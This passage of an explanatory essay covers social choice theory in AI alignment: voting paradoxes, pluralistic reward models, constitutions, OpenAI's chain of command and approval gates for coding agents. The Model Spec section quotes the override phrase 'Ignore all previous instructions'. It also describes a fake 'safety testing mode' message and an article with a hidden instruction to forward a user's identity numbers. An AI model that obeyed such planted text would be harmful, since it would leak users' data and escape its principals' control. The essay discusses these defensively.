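| Physician 2 | B | C | A |
| Physician 3 | C | A | B |

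Physicians 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each physician's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. Whichever reply the clinic chooses, two of the three physicians prefer the same other reply.

Sensible voting rules break such cycles in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
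| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Here 12 of the 23 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. C wins under the Borda count, the rule that ordinary reward modeling approximates. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates C for having the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which overrides the narrowest majority, the 12 who prefer A to B.

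Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It is reasonable to ask that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets both conditions.

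In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies this result to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because no voting rule stands out as the right one, two companies with identical raters could choose different rules and train models that behave differently. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish their voting rules with a model's other technical details.

Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the right of at least two people to each decide a private matter. In Sen's example, a prude and his lewd neighbour share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself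 reads the book, the neighbour reads it, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

Mishra concludes that any AI trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends models for narrower groups. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict. Mishra's example, in which two raters rank three statements about a political party, contains no conflict, because the second rater's favourite statement respects both raters' rights and overrides no preference they share.

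Arrow's conditions can also be relaxed. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem is to let the group's ranking of two options depend partly on other options. The Borda count does this, which is why reply B could beat A in the earlier example only when C was among the options.

Another way to avoid the problem is to rule out some rankings, much as List's result on connected statements ruled out some combinations of views. Majority cycles cannot arise if each physician prefers replies closer to their own level of caution. Physician 3 breaks this pattern by ranking the most cautious reply first, the least cautious second and the middle one last. A rule can also take into account how strongly people hold their preferences, which rankings leave out. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that democratic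 input is untenable, because which conditions a rule should meet depends on the decision.

Finally, a rule can return a lottery over options instead of a single ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, describes the "maximal lottery", which on average wins or ties against any other option or lottery. With the three physicians, it gives each reply a one-third chance. With the 23 voters, it picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. If one option beats all the others head to head, the lottery always picks it. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback aims at this lottery by training a model against versions of itself, without first reducing people's preferences to scores.

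The survey also compares how much average satisfaction different rules can lose in the worst case, depending on η, a measure of how reliably people choose the reply they like better. When η is large, the best possible average can be about η times the Borda winner's or more, but it is at most about η/2 times the maximal lottery's. No rule can improve on η/2 if each person gives one anonymous comparison. The worst-case loss grows with η because people who choose very reliably reveal less about how much they care.

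### Two rules, two winners

Two rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, 60% of the physicians preferred A to B and B to C, and the other 40% preferred B to C and C to A. Now suppose we also know how much each reply is worth to each group:

| Reply | Worth to the 60% group | Worth to the 40% group | Worth to the worse-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
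| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pairwise majority picks A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. A rule that makes the worse-off group as well off as possible picks B. The clinic could defend either choice, and more evidence about the physicians would not settle which rule to use.

### A panel that the designer picks

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have a system's designer choose whose judgments count. They built a filter for toxic social media comments using 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also gave personal details, including their race, gender, age and politics. If any score of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

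The filter judges a new comment as follows:

1. The designer describes who should fill twelve seats, for example six women and six men.
2. The system draws matching people at random from the raters in the dataset.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
4. The system averages the twelve predictions.
5. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the score of the median jury.

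The designer also sees how much scores vary between juries and can find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict. A jury's makeup can depend on the comment, so that, for instance, more women judge a comment about women's rights.

On new comments, jury learning's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same score. A version given only each rater's group memberships had an average error of 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. That may help explain why the simulated judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues, which were given only a profile, predicted individuals so poorly. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian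 raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning.

Gordon and colleagues compared the predicted average rating of ten people with their actual average on 550 comments. The prediction was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

They then asked 18 people who moderate online communities to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The study shows that the choice of jury matters, and that choice now belongs to a moderator who can see and defend it. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and no fact about toxicity could settle whether they were.

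The result depends on how the panel combines its members' judgments as well as on who gets the seats. Suppose a panel of twelve decides between replies A and B, with seven seats for the 60% group, which is as close to proportional as twelve seats allow. If the members vote, A wins by seven to five. If the panel averages what the replies are worth to its members, B wins by 0.77 to 0.58, and A would need nine supporters to win. Jury learning takes a majority vote when the output is a category and an average when it is a score, so the seemingly technical choice between the two kinds of output can change the winner.

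### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, let the data define the groups. They first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group by at least a certain amount. That amount grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They then replace the single model with several:

1. The researchers decide how many groups to look for and start one reward model for each.
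2. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. They retrain each model on its own raters, then reassign the raters, until the assignments settle.
4. They train the chatbot in small steps, each time raising the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but it doesn't need to know anything else about that person.

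In the larger experiments, GPT-4 played the raters, following written descriptions of what each group liked. The researchers first trained a single reward model on mixtures of two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
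| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority had twice as many raters as the minority, the model already did slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority. A developer who looked only at average accuracy in the 10 to 1 pool would see about 69% and might think the model was fine.

With 60 simulated users, the grouping step put everyone in the right group within four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the starting model. Across three pairs of groups, the MaxMin chatbot won between 54.5% and 60% of the time by each group's standards. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on a pool split 10 to 1 between the two groups won 54% to 56% of the time for the majority and 45% to 46% for the minority.

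Protecting the minority therefore did not visibly harm the majority in these tests. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about seven points, though the minority gained in all three pairs. Repeating the test with real raters would be more informative, because their groups are less clearly separated.

A rule of this kind can give better results if the chatbot varies its replies. In the clinic example, the chatbot can give A two times in seven and B five times in seven. Each group then gets an average of 0.71, compared with 0.6 for the worse-off group if the chatbot always gives B.

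Whoever sets the number of groups decides which minorities the rule protects. Suppose 2% of the physicians form a third group, who value C at 1 and the other replies at 0. To keep all three groups level, the chatbot has to give C 45% of the time, and everyone's average falls from 0.71 to 0.45. If the researchers had looked for only two groups, the 2% would have been placed in one of the others and had very little influence.

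The worst-off rule also depends on where each group's scale starts, which the raters' choices can't determine. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores, so subtracting 1 from every score in the 60% group's column would not change any choice the model predicts. But reply A would then be worth 0 to both groups and B would be worth −0.4 to the 60% group, so the rule would pick A instead of B.

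Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, avoid defining groups. They train a set of reward models so that, for any two replies, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the clinic example, 60% of the models would score A above B. The clinic could show patients both replies or draw a model at random for each conversation. A random draw might give a patient the reply that most physicians reject, as could the random ballot implicit in the 2023 debate proof.

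### Rules that must meet stated axioms

A developer can also start with axioms, the social choice term for properties that any acceptable rule should have, and look for a rule that satisfies them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models that score an output as a weighted sum of its features, with weights learned from raters.

They found that standard training can violate even unanimity, the requirement that if every rater prefers one output to another, the reward model must score it higher. Suppose every rater agrees that, among five replies, those with more useful facts are better. One reply also uses bullet points, which no rater cares about.

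| Reply | Useful facts | Bullet points | Raters' order | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | no | fifth | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | no | fourth | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | third | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | no | second | 0.19 |
| 5 | 20 | no | first | 1.26 |

The scores in the last column come from a training procedure that penalises the squared deviation from a one-point lead for the preferred reply in each pair. Every rater prefers reply 4 to reply 3, but the model scores reply 3 higher. It gives each fact only 0.06 points, because otherwise reply 5 would be too far ahead. At that value, facts can't account for reply 3's clear lead over the first two replies, so the model gives the bullet points as much value as four facts.

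The Bradley-Terry method would get this example right, but the theorem by Ge and colleagues shows that it fails in others. Halpern and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, report that later work extended the result to more complex reward models. The problem disappears if every output gets its own unconstrained score, but a useful reward model can't work that way because it has to score outputs that no rater has seen.

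Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An output's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head majority votes it wins. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the remaining output with the highest Copeland score, skipping any output that would give a ranking no setting of the feature weights could produce. If every rater prefers one output to another, the rule ranks the preferred output higher.

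The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second property means that if the reward model can produce a ranking that agrees with every majority vote, the rule returns that ranking. It would recover the raters' order in the five-reply example and put A first in the clinic example.

But it fails another attractive axiom, separability, which roughly requires that if two groups of raters would each produce the same ranking, the combined group would too. Ge and colleagues found that an alternative based on the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the raters, satisfies separability, but not once they also require unanimity. A designer who can't satisfy every axiom must choose among them, and raters could reasonably disagree about that choice too.

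The rule also assumes that every rater has compared every output on a fixed list, which no company could arrange for a chatbot. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests an algorithm that accepts incomplete preferences and majority cycles. The algorithm violates unanimity and majority consistency less often than a Bradley-Terry model of the same form, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy them.

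Another problem is that chatbots produce many near-copies of the same reply, which can split the vote for it. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a vote on where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 to 48. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split 26 to 26, so the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that counts only first choices.

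Duplicates can instead help an option under the Borda count. In the clinic example, C could be a slightly clumsier version of B without changing any votes, and its presence would be enough to lift B above A. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the June survey describes, correct for this by giving each reply less weight when others lie close to it. Their guarantee depends on how they measure closeness, so someone has to decide when two replies mean the same thing. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most work combining alignment and social choice still ignores how close the options are to one another.

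### Public votes on written principles

People can also vote on principles instead of replies. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces many human comparisons with a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model reads a prompt, two replies and some of the principles, then picks the better reply, and the reward model learns from those choices. Anthropic's researchers said they put together their first constitution in "a fairly ad-hoc way".

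Anthropic described an experiment with public input in October 2023, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, then wrote up in full. According to *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, it had four stages:

1. Members of the public submitted guidelines for AI behaviour through a voting system.
2. The researchers selected guidelines based on the votes.
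3. They grouped and rewrote these by hand to make a constitution.
4. They trained a model on the constitution and evaluated it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with the way judges apply law, reports that the public's model performed at least as well as the standard one. It also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The public could at least read those principles, which is harder to do with the weights of a reward model. But *C3AI* says that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so the evaluation might show that the model is good without showing that the public's votes are the reason.

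The people who turn votes into principles also have a good deal of influence. In the 2024 project, four of the researchers did that work together, deciding which guidelines meant the same thing and how to phrase the result.

Votes on separate principles also don't settle which one should give way when two conflict. Suppose 70% of the public approve "Answer the question the person asked" and 70% approve "Don't give a dose without knowing the person's medicines". Both go into the constitution, and they conflict when the woman asks about ibuprofen, so the language model that applies the constitution decides between them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles themselves as voters, each of which ranks the possible replies. A developer could then choose an explicit rule for combining the rankings, but Arrow's theorem would apply again, with principles in place of people.

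### What it costs to stop people exaggerating

A stated rule is easier to criticise than a hidden one, but also easier to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three raters scoring a reply from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If everyone is honest, the average is 5. If the first rater gives it a 0 instead, the average drops to 4, closer to the 3 that rater wanted. The median is 6 in both cases, so the first rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

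The worst-off rule also rewards exaggeration. In the clinic example, each group could expect an average of 0.71. If the 60% group acts as if reply B were worth nothing to it, the chatbot gives A and B equally often, which raises that group's real average to 0.8 and lowers the other group's to 0.5. Under pairwise majority, the 40% group can't change the result by lying, because A wins both its contests on the votes of the other 60%. But in a majority cycle, a few false votes can determine the winner.

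*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average satisfaction are both open to manipulation. In its example, a single rater controls the average by overstating a preference about a feature that no one, including that rater, cares about.

Gibbard's theorem applies to raters as it does to people sharing a robot, so ruling this out completely means following one rater or choosing between two fixed options. With k raters, either approach can yield as little as 1/k of the best achievable satisfaction, which is 1% for a hundred raters. This worst case occurs when the other 99 want the opposite of what the chosen rater wants, and more data from the raters doesn't improve it.

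The paper's remedy removes most of the incentive to lie, but not all of it. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, takes the median weight for every feature, and trains the system on a cautious version of the result. This requires that the system can adjust each feature independently, as if a chatbot could become more cautious without also giving longer answers. Under that assumption, each rater's possible gain from lying halves when every rater gives four times as many comparisons. Adding raters brings the result closer to the best one, but it also increases part of the error. To keep that part constant while doubling the raters, the company needs four times as many comparisons from each.

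A median also doesn't reflect how much people care, even when they answer honestly. In the earlier example of the college advice chatbot, the median leaves out the grant for low-income students, no matter how badly the minority needs it.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less pressing for reward models than for elections, because a reward model covers so many possible outputs and produces a scoring rule instead of a single winner. That seems right for paid raters, who usually have no stake in the outcome. The argument is less reassuring for a public vote on a constitution, where people take part because they want to influence how the AI behaves.

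### Voting rules inside debate and amplification

All these rules take ratings, comparisons or votes on principles as their input. Halpern and colleagues' survey follows them from the collection of feedback to the trained model but does not discuss combining any of them with debate or amplification. It does cover AI systems that help people deliberate and reach agreement, such as the "Habermas machine", which drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Debate and amplification are instead meant to help people supervise an AI whose work they can't check unaided.

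Jury learning would be the easiest to combine with debate. A fixed panel of predicted raters that votes by majority is a fixed judge, so the 2018 debate theorem applies to the panel's verdict. But the debaters would be training against predictions that missed real ratings by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so they would have an incentive to find arguments that persuade the predicted raters but not the real ones.

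The worst-off rule fits debate less easily, because debate needs one side's gain to be the other's loss. If Alice persuades 90% of one group and 20% of another, her score with the group that likes her least is 20% and Bob's is 10%, so the two scores don't add up to a fixed total. A designer could fix this by giving Alice 20% and Bob the remaining 80%, but then Alice has to persuade every group, while Bob only has to keep one unconvinced. That might suit a question such as whether a model is safe to release, with Alice arguing for release. It would be a poor way to choose between replies A and B, because the reply Alice defended would start at a disadvantage.

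In amplification, the company would have to decide where to apply the rule. An axiom can hold for every subquestion but fail for the final answer, as in the votes of the three release experts. Applying the rule only to final answers avoids this problem but requires the separate trees of copies discussed earlier.

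## Deployed assistants: ranking developers, operators and users

Under a voting rule, everyone's wishes have some effect on the result. OpenAI instead settles conflicts between the people its deployed models serve with a ranking it calls the chain of command. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

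| Level | Who sets it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI | Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, for example on conduct that could injure people directly |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that can vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The operator | Instructions for one product |
| User | The person using the product | Requests in the conversation |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Defaults that context alone can change, such as not swearing |

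OpenAI calls an operator a "developer", so in the clinic example the third level belongs to the clinic chain. Quoted emails, web pages and the assistant's own earlier replies have no authority unless an instruction with authority gives them some.

This ranking comes from the October 27, 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and false premises, and list no change to the order. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully follow the document, so the document's examples show intended behaviour.

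### One conflict, step by step

Suppose the clinic chain's policy team adds a line to the assistant's instructions telling it not to name doses. The woman with the sore knee then asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and how much. An assistant that followed the Model Spec would work through the conflict like this:

1. It collects every instruction that might apply, from the Model Spec, from any message OpenAI has added, from the clinic chain and from the patient.
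2. It gives each instruction the level of its source. The clinic's line gets Developer, and her request gets User.
3. It drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or the purpose of a higher one. Leaving out a dose probably breaks no Root or System rule, so the clinic's line stays and her request for a dose goes.
4. It drops any instruction that a later message at the same level has replaced.
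5. It follows what is left.

The assistant can still answer her first question, because the clinic forbade it to give doses but not warnings. It can ask which tablets she takes, explain the risk to her kidneys and send her to a pharmacist.

The patient can't change the result by insisting. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a maths tutor to give hints and never full solutions. A student types "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the solution, and the tutor replies with another hint. OpenAI also wants the assistant to disregard moral arguments from lower levels about how to apply higher-level rules, such as a claim that thousands of people will die if it refuses. New facts might change the result, however. If the patient says she has already swallowed twenty tablets, the danger to her might bring in a Root rule that didn't apply when she was only curious about the dose.

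The clinic's preference could also prevail if its instructions didn't mention doses. In another example, the operator of a recipe app tells the assistant only that it provides recipes and culinary advice. When a user asks for sports news, the assistant steers the conversation back to cooking because the request goes against the spirit of the operator's instructions. The model has to guess what the operator would want, and that guess overrides the user's explicit request. If the clinic chain had written only "Help patients book appointments and answer general questions", one model might give the dose and another might not.

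### What a ranking gains and gives up

Economists call this kind of rule a serial dictatorship. The highest-ranked person gets their way, and the next in line decides whatever the first left open. Dictatorship is the one kind of rule that Arrow's theorem allows, so a ranking can't produce a majority cycle, and adding a third reply can't reverse the order of the other two. Nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care, because the clinic's line has the same force whether the policy team cares a little or a great deal.

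For the same reason, a ranking does not take into account how much the patient cares. In the earlier example, naming the dose was worth 3 points to her, and leaving it out was worth 2 to the policy team. Under the ranking, the team's preference would prevail even if naming the dose were worth 300 points to her, unless the harm became serious enough to involve a Root rule.

Even if users can't gain by overstating a wish, they may gain by posing as someone of higher rank. The Model Spec deals with this by tying authority to the channel a message arrives through. The application labels each message as coming from OpenAI, the operator or the user, and the model can't change the label. A customer who orders a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar therefore has only a user's authority.

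### What the user keeps

Root rules protect users from some operator instructions. If the clinic chain told the assistant to assure every patient that ibuprofen is safe with any other medicine, obeying could injure someone, so a Root rule would probably override the instruction. The assistant would still follow a restriction that was merely unhelpful.

OpenAI promises more in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. People using them should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages operators to follow these principles but doesn't require them to, because the principles may not make sense in every product. Operators must still obey OpenAI's usage policies.

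OpenAI gives two reasons for allowing operators so much freedom. It expects operators with overly restrictive rules to be less competitive, and it points out that users can turn to its own products. Both reasons assume that users can go elsewhere. That may hold for a shopping assistant, but few patients choose a clinic for its chatbot. The Model Spec also acknowledges that users may not know about the operator's instructions, and a patient who doesn't know that the clinic has told its assistant not to discuss doses has less reason to look for another one.

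If she asks the same question in ChatGPT, no clinic outranks her, and she may well get an answer that includes the dose. One person can thus get two answers from the same model, because the product she uses determines whose standard applies.

### Two people of the same rank

When instructions at the same level conflict, the assistant follows the later one. Suppose the patient and her daughter share a phone. The patient asks for short answers without warnings, then the daughter asks for every warning. The assistant should list them, at least until the patient sends another message. Another relative's agreement with the patient would not change this unless that relative sent the latest message.

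This rule is sensible for one person, because people change their minds and the latest message is the best guide to what they want now. With two people, it treats a disagreement as a change of mind. The message format doesn't distinguish the two, because it records whether a message came from a user, but not which user. The database of comparisons in the 2017 reward-learning experiments also didn't record which person made each comparison.

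Under OpenAI's rule for longer tasks done on a user's behalf, such as booking a trip, the assistant first agrees with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. It must keep to that scope unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. Taken literally, this favours whoever set up the task, whereas ordinary chat favours the most recent speaker.

People within an operator can also disagree. The two physicians and the policy team all belong to the clinic chain, but the assistant receives only the chain's written instructions, so whoever edits them last decides the matter. The assistant would treat the instructions the same way whether they came from a committee, a vote or a junior employee with access to them. The ranking depends on the chain to settle its own disputes.

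### Disagreement inside OpenAI

Writing the Model Spec also involved disagreement. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the first draft, described shaping a model's behaviour as "often weighing differences of opinions". It gave the example of a security company that wants fake phishing emails to train a filter, though the same emails would help scammers. Someone at OpenAI has to decide such cases, and the model receives the decision as a single instruction in the finished document.

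The Model Spec does settle some conflicts between parts of OpenAI. Until September 2025, its fixed rules had the same authority as the system messages that OpenAI adds to conversations. OpenAI then renamed the fixed rules Root and ranked them above system messages. If a team at OpenAI now adds a system message announcing a "safety testing mode" and telling the model to ignore all safety policies, the model should still refuse to do what a Root rule forbids.

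When two Root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Irving and Askell suggested a similar fallback. In the clinic, defaulting to inaction again favours the policy team.

A model should also follow only the edition of OpenAI's rules it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. This stops a user from changing the model's behavior by pasting in an invented "new edition". It also means that if critics of a rule inside OpenAI win the argument and the company changes the text, models already in service should keep following the old majority's rule until OpenAI retrains them.

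According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that acted on its own idea of what benefits humanity would have to choose between people's conflicting ideas of it. The chain of command leaves that choice to OpenAI and, within its limits, to operators and users.

### People with no rank

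The daughter and the pharmacist have no place in the ranking if they never type a message, but the Model Spec's root rules still forbid helping a user to harm them. Under the Spec, assistants should also prefer actions that cause little disruption to people other than the user, and consider the likely wishes of third parties when interpreting an instruction.

Those wishes help to interpret an instruction, but they can't override it. Suppose the pharmacist emails the patient that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, and she pastes the email into the chat. The assistant should take the email into account as information, but the email has no authority unless the patient asks the assistant to follow the pharmacist's advice. Without that rule, anyone who could get text in front of the assistant could give it orders. OpenAI's example is a copied article on productivity with a hidden instruction to search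 the user's email for identity numbers and forward them to a stranger.

The Model Spec also bars the assistant from intervening on an outsider's behalf. It may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but it shouldn't contact the colleague on its own initiative, and it shouldn't report wrongdoing to the authorities. OpenAI says it monitors for misuse itself and may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police after human review. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the user to consider their interests, except in serious cases, where OpenAI decides whether to step in.

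### How guidelines reach the raters

Developers' judgments also shape a model before anyone talks to it, through the instructions they give to raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In "extension", they apply the developer's judgments to cases the developer has no time for. In "evidence", their answers give information about a fact or about what a community thinks. In "authority", they have some right to decide, because they represent the wider population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

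Each role calls for different raters, different questions and a different attitude to disagreement:

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is wrong |
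| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | A vote has to settle it |

Under extension, high agreement shows mainly that the raters understood their instructions. Suppose 60% of a company's raters think the clinic's assistant should name the usual dose and 40% think it shouldn't. If they judge by their own opinions, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time. Now the company adds a guideline to prefer replies without doses, and each rater follows it nine times in ten and their own opinion otherwise. Then 94% of the verdicts favour leaving out the dose and two raters agree 89% of the time, though nobody has changed their mind.

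A vague guideline can create disagreement among raters. Coyne points out that OpenAI's InstructGPT raters had to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A careful rater couldn't tell whether to judge this by the company's standards, the community's or their own. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some of the disagreement reported in the earlier studies of pooled raters comes from unclear questions rather than from mistakes or differing values, and a clearer question would remove it.

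Some projects mix the roles. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which fits the evidence role. But the researchers also ran a chat channel to discuss hard cases, and Coyne thinks this made the judgments less independent than they wanted, though perhaps unavoidably. He considers it flatly inconsistent to claim that raters speak for the public while dropping those who disagree with the developer.

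Such a claim can also disguise who is responsible, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". A developer that selects, instructs and overrules its raters, but tells the public that people chose the model's behaviour, appears to pass on responsibility that it still holds. OpenAI's published chain of command makes responsibility clearer than a reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons does, because OpenAI presents the rules as its own.

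Coyne would use different roles for different questions. He would leave matters of style largely to the developer, treat offensiveness as a question about community standards, and give representative groups real authority over political controversies. In the clinic, physicians could supply evidence on whether a dose is correct, while another body decided whether the assistant should name doses at all. He leaves open how to weigh the results when these processes conflict, saying only that one can ask which of the three roles should settle each conflict.

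### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI has also consulted the public about its rules. When it updated the Model Spec in September 2025, it reported several improvements "based on public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process". The same update clarified the wording on confidential system and operator messages, raised Root above System, and added the rules on the scope of an agent's actions.

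In Coyne's terms, this consultation looks like evidence about preferences. For it to count as authority, the participants would have to represent the people the models affect, and OpenAI would have to accept their decision even when it disagreed. OpenAI treats the Model Spec as its own document and revises it in response to feedback, so a participant's view matters to the extent that OpenAI finds it persuasive. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's votes affected the text of the constitution more directly.

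Consultation may still be the better choice for some rules. A majority could vote for something that harms a minority, and a company that has to answer for the result has reason to keep a veto. But the company should then say that it asked for advice, or it risks the misattribution that Coyne describes.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company was releasing the text into the public domain, so that anyone, including people who dislike it, could use and adapt it. That could help another developer, or an operator with its own model, but it doesn't change ChatGPT for its users.

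### Who approves an agent's actions

The usual safeguard for an AI agent that runs commands or edits files is an approval gate, which pauses risky actions until a person accepts or rejects them. The user or operator who set up the task has the authority to approve, but people in the same role may disagree about which actions to approve.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, deploying to a test site or deleting a folder. More than 40% were deliberately ambiguous. Three AI personas labelled each action as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Each persona was a language model instructed to behave like a cautious, a pragmatic or a strictly rule-following reviewer.

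The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. At least 42 actions, a third of the set, would therefore run without a pause under the pragmatic reviewer but wait under the cautious one. Agreement among all three personas was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious and rule-following personas agreed much more closely, at 0.71, than either did with the pragmatic one. A majority vote would therefore usually follow their standard, and replacing one of them with a second pragmatist would tend to shift the vote to the pragmatic standard.

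Because the prompts told the personas to differ, these figures show how much risk tolerance can change which actions are judged safe, not how much real reviewers disagree. Turan says human reviewers should repeat the test. Turan alone assigned the reference labels, marking 42 actions as safe, close to the cautious persona's total. The majority of the personas matched these labels 74% of the time.

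The gate itself contains another value judgment, about how much worse it is to let a forbidden action through than to interrupt the reviewer needlessly. Turan had a language model score most of the ambiguous actions for risk, then looked for the cutoff with the lowest total penalty, counting a needless interruption as 1 and a missed forbidden action as 50. With those penalties, if an action can only be safe or forbidden, it is better to interrupt the reviewer whenever the chance that it is forbidden exceeds 2%. If a miss counted as 5, the threshold would be 20%. Under Turan's penalties, the best policy on these hard cases was to send almost everything to the reviewer.

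People get tired, however, and start clicking "approve". OpenAI advises against making an agent's scope too narrow for the same reason, since constant requests could train users to confirm everything. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which sent 64% of all actions. Both figures depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

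Having several people judge each action also makes fatigue worse. Suppose three such reviewers face 75 actions. If they divide the work, each reviews 25 and catches every dangerous one. If all three vote on every action and tire at the same rate, the majority vote catches about 67% of the dangerous ones, because all three are exhausted by the end. Dividing the work is clearly better in this model if the reviewers share a standard. If they don't, an action that one reviewer would stop may run because it was assigned to a colleague.
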